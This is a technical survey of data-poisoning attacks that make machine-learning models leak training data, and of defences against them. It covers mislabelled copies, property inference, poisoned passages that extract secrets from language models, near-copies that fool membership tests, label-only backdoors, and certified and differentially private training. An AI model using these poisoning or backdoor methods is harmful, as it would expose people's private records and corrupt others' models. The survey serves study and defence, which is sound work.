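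The team also tried an attack in which the attacker sees only the model's labels, adds mislabelled copies of a row one at a time, and counts how many it takes to change the model's answer. Rows already in the context need more copies because their true label counteracts the false ones. This attack reached an average AUC of 0.81 and found 29.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Chameleon has to estimate the right number of copies on shadow models because the attacker gets only one chance to poison the training data. When a model reads its examples from the context, an attacker who can keep editing that context can find the number by trial, since the model doesn't need to be retrained after each change.

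## Poisoning that exposes many records or the whole dataset

Mislabelled copies expose one record at a time, and the attacker has to choose that record before training. An attacker who supplies a large share of the training data can make everyone else's records easier to detect and choose which ones to test after training. With a smaller share, an attacker can still learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as what proportion of a clinic's patients are women.

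### Two parties who pool their data

Suppose two hospitals train a model on their combined records, and one of them wants to know which patients the other has treated. In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 photographs. Each party contributed 12,500 images, and the malicious party gave all its images the same label, picked at random from the ten classes. About a tenth of those images already belonged to that class, so roughly 45% of the labels in the pooled data were false.

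The malicious party then ran the LiRA attack on the other party's images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 16% of them, up from 9% without poisoning. Poisoning helped more when the attacker wanted to find half of the images, cutting the share of non-members wrongly flagged from 24% to 3%. With 12,500 members and as many non-members, this attacker would flag 6,250 members either way, but would wrongly flag 375 non-members instead of 3,000. The share of flagged images that were members would rise from 68% to 94%.

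Counting labels suggests why this works. If the malicious party labels everything "truck", the pooled data contain about 1,250 ships labelled "ship" and another 1,250 labelled "truck", so the network gives a ship it has never seen a probability of "ship" near 50%. Training on a correctly labelled ship adjusts the network in proportion to its error, which is about 0.5 at that probability and almost zero when the probability of "ship" is already near 100%. Each of the honest party's ships therefore has more influence on the network's answer for that ship.

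Relabelling half of the data exposes any one record much less than adding mislabelled copies of that record. For the 5% of images that were hardest to detect without poisoning, relabelling raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 3.7%, while four mislabelled copies of each target raised it to 43%.

Using the same false label throughout worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but random wrong labels did slightly better on Texas100, a set of hospital records. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weaker when the malicious party submitted images from other datasets or pure noise. The attack therefore works better with real data of the right kind, which a hospital in a joint project would have.

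Tramèr and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the jointly trained model. It was probably low, since half the images in nine of the ten classes had the same false label. The honest party would notice the low accuracy when it tested the model, but by then the malicious party would have a copy too.

Some models contain whole training records. An SVM, for example, can store the records that determine its boundary, called support vectors, and anyone with the model file can read them. Tramèr and colleagues trained SVMs on 2,000 images of two kinds of clothing and added 200 images with flipped labels, a poisoning rate α of 9.1%. This raised the number of clean images stored in a linear SVM from 121 to 512. The false labels blur the boundary between the classes, so many more records lie close enough to affect its position.

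### Why secure computation does not prevent this

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. It guarantees that nobody learns more than they would if a trusted outsider collected the data, computed the result and announced it. This is strong protection if the result reveals little. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer and learn nothing else about each other's wealth.

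The guarantee does not limit what the result itself reveals. Suppose two bidders use such a protocol to calculate the higher of their bids. If one of them follows every step of the protocol but enters zero instead of a real bid, the result is the other's bid.

When the result is a neural network, nobody knows in advance how much it reveals about the training data, and mislabelled data can make it reveal more. The protocol also hides each party's records from the others, so the honest hospital cannot see that its partner's labels are all the same.

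### Exposing one class

An attacker interested in one group, such as patients with a particular diagnosis, can target a single class. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022). They took networks that others had trained to turn images into features, and trained only the final layers, which turn features into labels. The attacker added 1,000 images to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images, making α 9.1%.

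In the simpler attack, the attacker collects images of the target class, such as aeroplanes, and gives them wrong labels from the other nine classes. The team divided the 1,000 added labels evenly among all ten classes, so about 900 were wrong. Among all the aeroplanes, the correct label still outnumbered each wrong one by about 11 to 1, so "aeroplane" remained the best prediction for a new aeroplane. But to fit the training data, the network had to memorise details of individual aeroplanes, which made it easier to tell which ones were in that data.

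The second attack leaves every label correct. The attacker takes an image of a cat and changes each pixel value by at most 6% of the brightness range, so that the network's features for the image resemble those of an aeroplane. A person still sees a cat, but the final layers receive what looks like an aeroplane labelled "cat", which has much the same effect as a flipped label. To calculate the changes, the attacker has to know which pretrained network the developer uses.

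The table gives results for ResNet50, a widely used image network, averaged over the ten possible target classes. "Found" is the share of members of the target class identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Added images | AUC, final layers trained | Found | Accuracy | AUC, all layers trained | Found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.1% | 84.8% | 0.58 | 1.3% | 90.3% |
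| Wrong labels | 0.93 | 7.4% | 83.2% | 0.94 | 13.4% | 88.4% |
| Correct labels, altered images | 0.86 | 1.7% | 83.8% | 0.59 | 1.3% | 90.1% |

When only the final layers were trained, both attacks made members of the target class much easier to rank above non-members, and accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points respectively. However, the second attack hardly increased the number of near-certain identifications. The team scored records by modified entropy and applied one threshold to all of them, a method that takes little compute but is weak. They also report that the poison helped a stronger attack.

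Aeroplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so if they accounted for the whole 1.6-point loss in accuracy, recall on them fell by 16 points.

When the developer trained all the layers instead of only the last ones, the attack with altered images stopped working. The network learned to classify the altered cats as cats again, so they no longer affected the aeroplanes. The attack with wrong labels became more effective, because a network that can adjust all its layers can memorise more.

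Wrong labels also reduced accuracy more when there were fewer classes. One test used images of tissue that might contain cancer, with only two classes, and the attacker added 5,000 images to 10,000, making α 33%. The AUC for ResNet50 rose from 0.54 to 0.70, but accuracy fell from 89.1% to 82.0%, which a hospital would probably notice.

The attacker also needs images very similar to the developer's. When Chen and colleagues took the mislabelled aeroplanes from another photo collection, the AUC rose by at most 0.07, and with mislabelled cats it sometimes fell slightly. The network can probably distinguish the two collections and memorise the false labels without changing how it processes the developer's own images. Early stopping, stronger regularisation and differentially private training each removed most of the added leakage.

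### Missing details and secret numbers

Poisoning also helped Tramèr and colleagues recover missing details and secret numbers, as described earlier. Adding 16 mislabelled copies per person cut the share of men wrongly classified as women from 39% to 1.2% when the attacker wanted to identify half of the women in the income data.

To measure how much a language model gives away about a six-digit number, the team ranked all million possibilities by how likely the model made them. The secret's exposure is

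log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number),

so each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs. The maximum, when the true number comes first, is 19.9 bits.

| Attack | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Ranking by the model's own probabilities | 3.1 bits |
| Correcting for numbers that other models also find likely | 7.4 bits |
| The same, with 64 false continuations of the passage before the secret | 9.2 bits |
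| The same, with that passage also chosen by the attacker | 11.4 bits |

The correction in the second row uses shadow models. Every language model assigns a higher probability to 123456 than to 418463, so a high probability for 123456 reveals little about the training data. An attacker without shadow models who could use both kinds of poisoning still reached 7.3 bits, so write access helped about as much as the ability to train similar models.

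If the developer joins each user's texts together for training, an attacker could choose the passage before a secret by sending the victim a message just before the victim types the secret. Computer code and random words worked well as passages because the model could not easily predict what came next. Passages in foreign languages did not help. With both kinds of poisoning, the attacker recovered 42% of the secrets within 100 guesses, compared with 10% without poisoning.

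These were small models trained on about 3 million tokens, so the 64 poisoned passages made up 0.3% of the text. The experiment does not show how many passages an attacker would need to extract a secret from a large commercial model.

### Finding out how common a property is

Property inference means working out what share of the training records has some characteristic. This share can be sensitive even if it identifies nobody. For example, several companies might train a spam filter on their combined emails, and one of them might want to know what share of the others' emails is negative in tone. A sudden rise in that share before quarterly results could mean a competitor is in trouble.

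Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar showed in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) how false labels can make a filter reveal this share, even if the filter gives only its answer and no probability. Suppose the attacker supplies 10% of the training set and knows that either 30% or 70% of the clean emails are negative.

1. The attacker submits only negative emails and labels them all "spam".
2. If 30% of the clean emails are negative, the attacker's emails make up 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%, of all negative emails in the training set. If 70% are negative, they make up only 14%.
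3. The attacker picks a negative email that is hard to classify, with a 37% probability of being spam according to the clean data. The added emails raise this to 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.37, or 54%, in the first case and to 46% in the second.
4. A filter that gives the more likely answer calls the email "spam" in the first case and "legitimate" in the second. The attacker asks about many such emails and goes by the majority of the answers.

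In general, let p be the attacker's share of the training set, t the share of clean records with the property, and q the clean probability of the label the attacker uses. The probability after poisoning is

(p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p)).

The poison changes the result more when the property is rarer. In the example, only negative emails with a clean probability between 31% and 42% get different answers in the two cases. If too few emails fall in that range, the attack fails.

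The attacker finds suitable queries by training a group of models on similar data and looking for records on which their predictions differ. Chase and colleagues then trained shadow models on datasets with each of the two possible shares, and used these models' answers to learn which queries were informative. The next table shows how often the attack picked the right share for logistic regression models trained on 1,000 census records to predict high incomes. Guessing would be right half the time.

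| Property and possible shares | No poisoning | With poisoning | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: 40% or 60% | 61% | 99% | 3% |
| Black people: 10% or 25% | 55% | 97% | 5% |
| A random yes-or-no value: 5% or 15% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

The random value had no connection with income or any other detail in the records, so it was of no use to a model trained on clean data. The attacker's labels created a connection whose strength depended on how many clean records had the value. An earlier attack that read the model's internal parameters, without poisoning, did well on gender and race but was right only 52% of the time for the random value.

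Too much poison can weaken the attack. In one test on emails, the attack became less accurate once about 30% of the training set came from the attacker, because too little clean data remained to affect the model. The poisoned models also predicted the attacker's label more often, which lowered their precision, especially on the census data.

Property inference works best on models that generalise well, unlike membership inference, which relies on models memorising individual records. In the census experiments, the attack's accuracy fell from 100% to 81% as the networks grew from one hidden layer to five. It recovered to 92% when the largest network had 10,000 training records instead of 1,000 and the attacker had more shadow models. Reducing overfitting therefore may not help against property inference. Chase and colleagues also point out that differential privacy doesn't guarantee protection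 against it, because it limits what a model reveals about one record, not about a whole dataset.

### Using probabilities to need less poison

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) improved the attack for models that report probabilities. With only 0.4% of the training set poisoned, the improved attack could tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of the records in a census dataset had a particular property.

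The formula shows why so little poison is enough. If the attacker's label has a clean probability of 5% for some record, poisoning raises it to about 32% when 1% of the clean records have the property and to 15% when 3.5% do. Both values are below one half, so the model gives the same answer, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can easily tell the two cases apart.

SNAP averages over many records with the property, so it needs at most four shadow models, compared with hundreds or thousands for earlier attacks. It can also determine whether the training data contain any record with the property, and did so with accuracy above 95% using at most eight poisoned records. An attacker might use it to learn whether a clinic has treated anyone with a rare disease, without having any patient's record.

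With 3% of the data poisoned, SNAP estimated the proportion of women correctly 91% of the time, and the earlier attack did so 57% of the time. The 57% figure conflicts with the 99% that Chase and colleagues reported for their attack on gender at the same poisoning rate. The two tests may have used different settings, such as the proportions to be distinguished, so the size of SNAP's advantage is uncertain.

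### Poisoning in every round of federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker can send new poison in every round and observe how the shared model changes. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who sends an update computed from a target record with a wrong label. This raises the model's loss on the correctly labelled record. If an honest participant is training on that record, their updates lower the loss again. The attacker therefore treats a record as a likely member of the training data if the model keeps classifying it correctly. However, the model could also keep classifying a typical record correctly when it is in nobody's data, because honest participants train on many similar records.

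Servers often discard updates that point in an unusual direction, so the attacker has to disguise the poison. In Mo and colleagues' attack, the malicious update is

α_s × (update from mislabelled targets) + (update from correctly labelled records),

where α_s sets the strength of the poison. The attacker chooses the correctly labelled records one at a time, then adjusts α_s. The aim is to differ from the honest updates as much as possible without exceeding the largest angle between any two of them. The server may then discard an honest update instead of the malicious one. As a defence, the team proposes discarding the updates whose direction differs most from the majority, which they say reduces the leakage only to a degree.

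Luan, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, use a similar idea with a less informed attacker, who knows neither the details of the model nor anything about the honest participants' data. The attacker tries to change the model's prediction for a record and follows the effect over time. If honest participants are training on the record, the prediction should be harder to change. This resembles the attack on tabular models that counts the mislabelled copies needed to change a prediction.

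Luan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores competitive with most earlier attacks, though neither measure shows how many near-certain identifications the attack makes. The attack got past two existing defences, but was less successful against a detection method the team designed for it using randomised responses.

### Poison that causes false accusations

*What Really is a Member?* describes an attack that makes a membership test flag a target text that was never in the training data. The attacker starts with a text that the test would accept as a match for the target, then replaces words until it no longer counts as a match, while keeping the model's internal response close to its response to the target. A model trained on such texts responds to the target as if it had been trained on it.

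The team fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 100,000 texts. They included 500 test texts containing personal details and left out another 500. For each absent text, the attacker replaced ten of the training texts with poisoned ones. Without poisoning, the best of five membership tests had an AUC of only 0.63. With poisoning, its AUC fell to 0.02, so it scored the absent text higher than the real member in about 98% of pairs.

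This result counts only an exact copy as a match, but a model trained on ten near-copies has arguably in effect used the text. The team therefore repeated the experiment, counting any text that shares a run of seven tokens with the target as a match. Deleting tokens from the target at regular intervals avoided such runs, and training on the resulting texts lowered the AUC of the same test from 0.65 to 0.25.

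Hiding a real member takes less effort. Under the looser definition, replacing one matching text with a rewritten one could make the test miss the target, even though the training data still contained a match. When the attacker caused both kinds of error, the AUC fell to 0.09.

Poisoning also misled dataset inference, which combines evidence from many texts to test whether a developer used a whole collection. The test compares the collection's scores with those of texts known not to have been used. For an unused collection, it gave a p-value of 0.95 without poisoning, correctly giving no evidence of use. Poisoning lowered the p-value to below 0.001, which would normally count as very strong evidence of use.

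The proof that better tests are easier to fool uses a test's advantage, here the average score it gives to members minus the average score it gives to non-members. The sum of the advantages with and without poisoning cannot exceed the error with which the poison imitates the texts it replaces. If the imitation is perfect, the sum is at most zero, so a test that normally scores members 0.3 higher than non-members on average will score them at least 0.3 lower after poisoning. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, so they do not show how many poisoned texts an attacker would need during pretraining.

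A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when someone may have planted near-copies. Suppose a test flags 60% of members and 1% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 60. If there is a 5% chance that someone planted enough near-copies of a non-member text to make the test flag it, the false-positive rate rises to about 6%, and a positive result multiplies the odds by only about 10. A court would have particular reason to consider this in a copyright case, because the author bringing the claim could have planted the copies.

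## Finding wrong labels and training despite them

A developer who suspects that some labels are false can correct or delete them before training, or limit each label's influence during training. Most of these defences aim to protect accuracy, but protecting accuracy does not necessarily reduce privacy leakage.

### Letting the neighbours decide

The most harmful flips often affect records far from the boundary between classes, so the flipped records tend to be among records with a different label. Paudice and colleagues use this pattern to clean the data. For each record, their rule finds the k most similar other records. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold between 50% and 100%, the rule assigns that label to the record.

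If a lottery scam is labelled "legitimate" but eight of its nine nearest neighbours (89%) are labelled "spam", a threshold of 80% means the rule changes the scam's label to "spam". If only six of the nine (67%) were labelled "spam", the false label would stay.

This method easily repairs random flips. With two well-separated classes, nine neighbours and a threshold of 50%, it cuts the share of false labels from 20% to 2%.

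Paudice and colleagues tested the rule against their own greedy attack, with 20% of the labels flipped. After cleaning, the error was close to its level without flipped labels for tumours and spam, and slightly higher for handwritten digits. Without an attack, cleaning made the classifiers slightly worse. But the team chose k using 100 trusted records, as many as the training set held, so a developer with those records could have trained on them instead.

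The rule can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. A patient with a rare disease may have readings so ordinary that all nine neighbours are healthy, and the rule then relabels the patient as healthy whatever the threshold. Where the classes overlap, such mistakes affect the rarer class more, although Paudice and colleagues expected them to affect both classes about equally. If 30% of patients with certain symptoms have the disease, a majority of nine such neighbours is healthy about 90% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the rule therefore relabels about 90% of the sick patients as healthy and only about 10% of the healthy ones as sick.

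The rule fails when flips are concentrated in one region, because false labels then outnumber correct ones there. An attacker who flips the labels on 600 of 1,000 similar newsletters in a set of 10,000 messages corrupts 6% of all labels but 60% of those around each newsletter. At least five of a newsletter's nine neighbours then have false labels 73% of the time, so cleaning raises the number of false newsletter labels from 600 to about 730. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated flips for future work.

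They measured only classification error, not leakage. The rule's effect on mislabelled copies that expose a chosen record would depend on the number of copies. Suppose an attacker adds copies of a ship picture labelled "truck", the other pictures nearby are correctly labelled ships, and the rule uses nine neighbours and a threshold of 50%. With up to four copies, most of each picture's neighbours are labelled "ship", so all the labels become correct. With five, the original's neighbours are the five copies and four ships, so the rule relabels it "truck". Each copy has only four other copies among its neighbours, so the rule relabels it "ship". The original ends up as the only mislabelled picture in the group, which could make it easier to detect.

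### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

A developer can change how training uses the labels instead of changing the labels themselves. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two corrections for flips that depend only on a record's true class. Both use a table of flip rates, the probabilities that a record of one class carries the label of another.

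For example, suppose 20% of spam carries the label "legitimate" and all legitimate mail has the right label. Ordinary training would settle on a spam probability of 80% for an unmistakable scam. The "forward" correction converts the model's spam probability p into the probability of seeing the label "spam", which is 0.8p, and computes the loss from that:

label "spam": −ln(0.8p)

label "legitimate": −ln(1 − 0.8p).

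If 80% of the copies of the scam are labelled "spam", the average loss is now lowest at p = 1, the correct answer. The correction reduces the influence of false labels. When p is 99%, a copy labelled "legitimate" pulls on an ordinary model's score with a strength of 0.99, but on the corrected model's score with a strength of only 0.04.

The "backward" correction combines the losses for different labels. In the example, a message labelled "spam" receives 1.25 times the loss for "spam" minus 0.25 times the loss for "legitimate", while a message labelled "legitimate" keeps its ordinary loss. Averaged over real spam, this gives

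0.8 × (1.25 L_spam − 0.25 L_legitimate) + 0.2 × L_legitimate = L_spam,

which is exactly the loss with clean labels. The corrected loss for a single message can be negative, however, and the forward correction did better in the experiments.

To estimate the flip rates, Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels and look for inputs that certainly belong to one class. If the network assigns an unmistakable scam an 80% probability of "spam" and 20% of "legitimate", they estimate that 20% of spam is mislabeled as legitimate. The method requires such clear inputs and enough data for the network to estimate its probabilities well. Errors in the estimated flip rates were the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

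An attacker who chooses which labels to flip breaks the assumption that flip rates depend only on class. Suppose newsletters make up a tenth of legitimate mail and the attacker relabels half of them as spam. The clearest legitimate messages, such as replies from colleagues, still have correct labels, so the flip rate estimated from them is zero and the correction does nothing. Even a developer who knew the average rate of 5% would correct far too little for newsletters and too much for everything else.

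*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) similarly objects to an earlier correction for SVMs, which assumed that flips were independent and equally likely. The threat model of *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats random flips and human errors as the special case of an attacker with no strategy.

Patrini and colleagues tested accuracy but not privacy leakage. The forward correction reduces the effect of false labels on training, so it might make a model less likely to memorise them, but confirming this would require a membership-inference test.

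### Drowning the attacker's flips in random ones

A certified defence proves, for each prediction, that flipping up to a certain number of training labels cannot change it, whichever labels the attacker chooses. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) obtained such guarantees by adding more false labels, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*.

Imagine making many copies of the training set, flipping each label in each copy with probability q, training a classifier on every copy and taking a majority vote. The attacker's flips now matter less, because the defender's own noise could have produced the same labels by chance. If a share p of the classifiers votes for the winning class, then with two classes the result cannot change as long as the number of flips r satisfies

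r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With a 99% vote, the formula certifies a prediction against no flips at q = 10%, four at 30% and 19 at 40%. Heavier noise also makes the classifiers disagree more, so the defender has to balance the two effects. A slower calculation certifies against about twice as many flips for the same vote.

Training thousands of classifiers would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear models fitted by least squares. Because such a model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, a formula can bound the vote share without training any noisy copies. The models' inputs were features from networks trained without the suspect labels.

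On CIFAR-10, the method classified half of the test images correctly, with a guarantee that flipping up to 175 labels (0.35%) would not change those answers. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker who flipped at most 23 labels for each test photograph could change more than 99% of an ordinary model's answers. With the same number of flips, the smoothed classifier was still guaranteed to classify 81.3% of the photographs correctly.

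Rosenfeld and colleagues borrowed ideas from differential privacy but did not test for privacy leakage. A guarantee against one flip means that the prediction cannot depend on any single training label, but it does not hide whether a record's input was in the training data.

### Why a lead of 21 votes withstands 10 flips

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simpler guarantee that also works with neural networks. The developer divides the training records into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote.

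Each label belongs to one part, so one flip can change at most one model and one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead is 21, ten flips leave it at one or more, so the answer doesn't change. An eleventh flip could put the runner-up ahead by one. With a lead of 20, ten flips could produce a tie, so the guarantee depends on how the program breaks ties.

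The proof requires that flipping a label never moves a record to another part, since that would change two models. Levine and Feizi therefore ignore the labels when they divide the data. They sort the images by pixel values and assign them to the parts in that order. They also fix the random seeds and the order of training, so that a model whose data are unchanged always makes the same predictions.

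More parts allow a larger lead but leave each model with fewer labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Number of parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips withstood for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

A model can reach 75.83% accuracy with 50 labels because all the models share features that a network learned from the 50,000 images without their labels. This works only if the images are trustworthy. When the attacker could also add or remove images, Levine and Feizi had to train each model from scratch on its own part of the data. With 50 parts, the vote was 70.16% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstood only nine added or removed records.

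The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one flipped label can change a model's answer. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many flips it takes to change each model's answer. Suppose ten models split 7–2–1 between three classes and changing any model's answer takes 50 flips. The attacker has to change three models' answers to reverse the result, which takes 150 flips, so the vote withstands 149. Assuming one flip per model would certify the result against only two flips.

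With one type of model on CIFAR-10, this calculation certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts but only 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only images that the vote classifies correctly, whereas Levine and Feizi's cover all test images, so 219 is not directly comparable with 392. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, using a single model instead of a vote.

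Their results cast doubt on the value of dividing the data into many small parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argued that, if its conjecture holds and the models use data as efficiently as possible, voting among separately trained models is as robust as any method can be, up to a constant factor. A one-quarter advantage for fewer parts is compatible with that claim. The newer certificates are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. Real networks only approximate infinitely wide ones.

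Neither team ran leakage attacks, but the counting argument also applies to privacy. If a hash of each record decides which part it goes into, removing one record also changes at most one vote. An answer with a lead of three or more is therefore the same with or without any given record. The vote counts could still reveal whether a record was included, and an attacker who can add data might push the vote close to a tie, as in the attack on the clinic's nearest-neighbour program.

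### Two honest clients against one

Voting can also protect federated learning. In *BRFID*, a study of network intrusion detection, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (September 2026) simulated three clients that each trained a random forest of 100 trees on their own traffic. One client flipped a share of its labels at random. The server pooled all 300 trees and took a majority vote.

| Labels flipped by one client | Accuracy of that client's forest | Accuracy of the pooled forest |
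|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

Even if all 100 trees from the poisoned client misclassify an input, the pooled forest gets it wrong only if about a quarter of the 200 honest trees also misclassify it. On traffic this easy to classify, the honest trees almost never made that many errors. If two of the three clients were dishonest, the attackers would control most of the trees.

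Muallem and colleagues suggest that the server could find a poisoned client by testing each forest on a trusted test set. This would work at a flip rate of 40% or more, but at 20% the client's accuracy was only 0.14 percentage points below its clean level. An attacker who flipped only the labels of one rare kind of intrusion might lower accuracy even less.

The results come from a single run with three clients, and the reported score of 84.33% is hard to reconcile with the described label flipping. With two classes and 60% of labels flipped at random, a forest should learn the opposite of the truth and score far below 50%. The higher score suggests that the flips were not uniformly random, perhaps because the code changed only the labels of attack examples.

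Most federated systems average the clients' model parameters instead of pooling trees, so a poisoned client affects the shared model directly. If three clients propose changing a parameter by 0.1, 0.2 and 50, the average is 16.8. One form of robust averaging uses the median instead, which here is 0.2. The median helps less when the poisoned update looks ordinary, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi showed that gradient-guided label flips can get past two robust forms of averaging. Muallem and colleagues plan to test averaging but have so far measured only the accuracy of pooled trees. Pooling does not hide what an honest client's trees reveal about its records.

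### A backdoor made only of labels

The hardest case for these defences is a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing labels alone. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam audited FLIP, an existing attack of this kind. The attacker calculates which false labels will steer training towards a model that already contains the backdoor. Flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels made a network classify 99.7% of test trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

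Certificates don't cover an attack this large. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee from partition voting also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. But a vote among 1,000 models can never guarantee an answer against more than 500 flips, a third of the number in this attack.

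Simple checks fail partly because the flips are spread over several classes. Of the 1,500 flipped images, 1,297 were trucks and 1,209 were relabelled "deer". A developer would not know to inspect either class, and even one who did would miss 203 flips by checking only trucks, or 291 by checking only images labelled "deer".

Several well-known defences have a more serious problem because they train a model on the suspect data and look for images that stand out in the poisoned model's features. Training brings the features of flipped images close to those of other images with the same false label, so the flipped images no longer stand out.

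To test this explanation, Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on different features. They used an attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats, and measured the probability that a randomly chosen false label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one (the AUC). The AUC was 0.546 with the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from the same kind of network as the poisoned model, but trained on clean labels. The check therefore failed because the false labels had spoiled the poisoned model's features.

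The most effective audit averages the DINOv2 features of each class's images, excluding the least typical fifth. It then deletes images that match another class's average much better than their own class's. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE, a defence that uses the poisoned model's features. Each result is the average of three networks retrained on the remaining images.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
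|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a network trained on clean labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the pattern as cats, so the audit left a real but much weaker backdoor. Dogs are harder to protect because some look like cats. Before running the attacks, the team counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from the labels of most neighbours. There were 265 such dogs for the label "cat", but no such trucks for "deer". The audit also left an attack success rate of about 24% on two other pairs of classes, which had 72 and 82 such images.

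A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. Against the dog attack, a standard method for finding label errors had an AUC of 0.959, slightly above the class-average audit's 0.951. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the retrained network misclassified 67.3% of the dogs with the pattern after the standard method and 25.7% after the audit. AUC did not capture this difference because it depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, and a developer deletes only those at the top.

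An attacker who knew about the class-average audit could choose flips so that it found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%. In a further test in which the developer deleted 5% of the data, this attacker's success rate was 22.2% with the neighbour check and 24.2% with the class-average audit, a difference too small to separate from chance. Deletion lowered the success rate by only four or five points because hiding the flips had already weakened the backdoor substantially.

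Dey and Islam tested one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 suits CIFAR-10 unusually well because its training images included similar everyday objects. Its features might separate the classes less clearly on medical scans or satellite images. The audit adds about 8% to the computation needed to train the network once.

The team measured accuracy and attack success, not leakage. In principle, the audit should also catch mislabelled copies of a typical record. Sixteen copies of a ship hardly change the average of 5,000 trucks, so they cannot protect one another from detection as they can in a neighbour vote. The audit might miss copies of an unusual ship that resembles a truck. If it deleted copies only when the original was absent, it would reveal whether the original was in the data, as one duplicate filter did.

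## Noise used as protection

Noise can damage a model or expose its training records, but developers can also add noise to protect those records. Whether noise exposes or protects a record depends on how it changes that record's influence on the model.

Membership inference works best when training on a record shifts the model's score for that record by much more than the score varies at random. Mislabelled copies of the record make the shift larger, and the attacker can account for their effect because they are in the data whether or not the original is. Noise added by the developer instead increases the random variation. The attacker cannot subtract this noise because the developer draws it at random and keeps it secret.

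### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, define it for a training algorithm M that involves some randomness. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

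Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

The allowance δ in (ε, δ)-differential privacy has to be tiny. An algorithm that publishes each record with probability δ satisfies the definition, and with 100,000 records and a δ of 0.00001, it would publish one record on average.

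### Clipped gradients and added noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training in two places.

1. The algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is the clipping step.
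3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every parameter's total, with a standard deviation of C times a chosen multiplier.
4. It moves the model's parameters by a small multiple of the result and starts again with a new batch.

Clipping limits what one record can contribute to each step, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. When Chen and colleagues used DP-SGD against the attacks that expose one class, they set both the clipping limit C and the noise multiplier to 1 and trained for 20 epochs on 10,000 images in batches of 100. Each image takes part in about 20 of the 2,000 steps, so its contributions add up to at most about 20, even if they all point the same way. The noise in that direction, summed over all the steps, has a standard deviation of about 45 (the square root of 2,000), which makes the image's contribution hard to detect.

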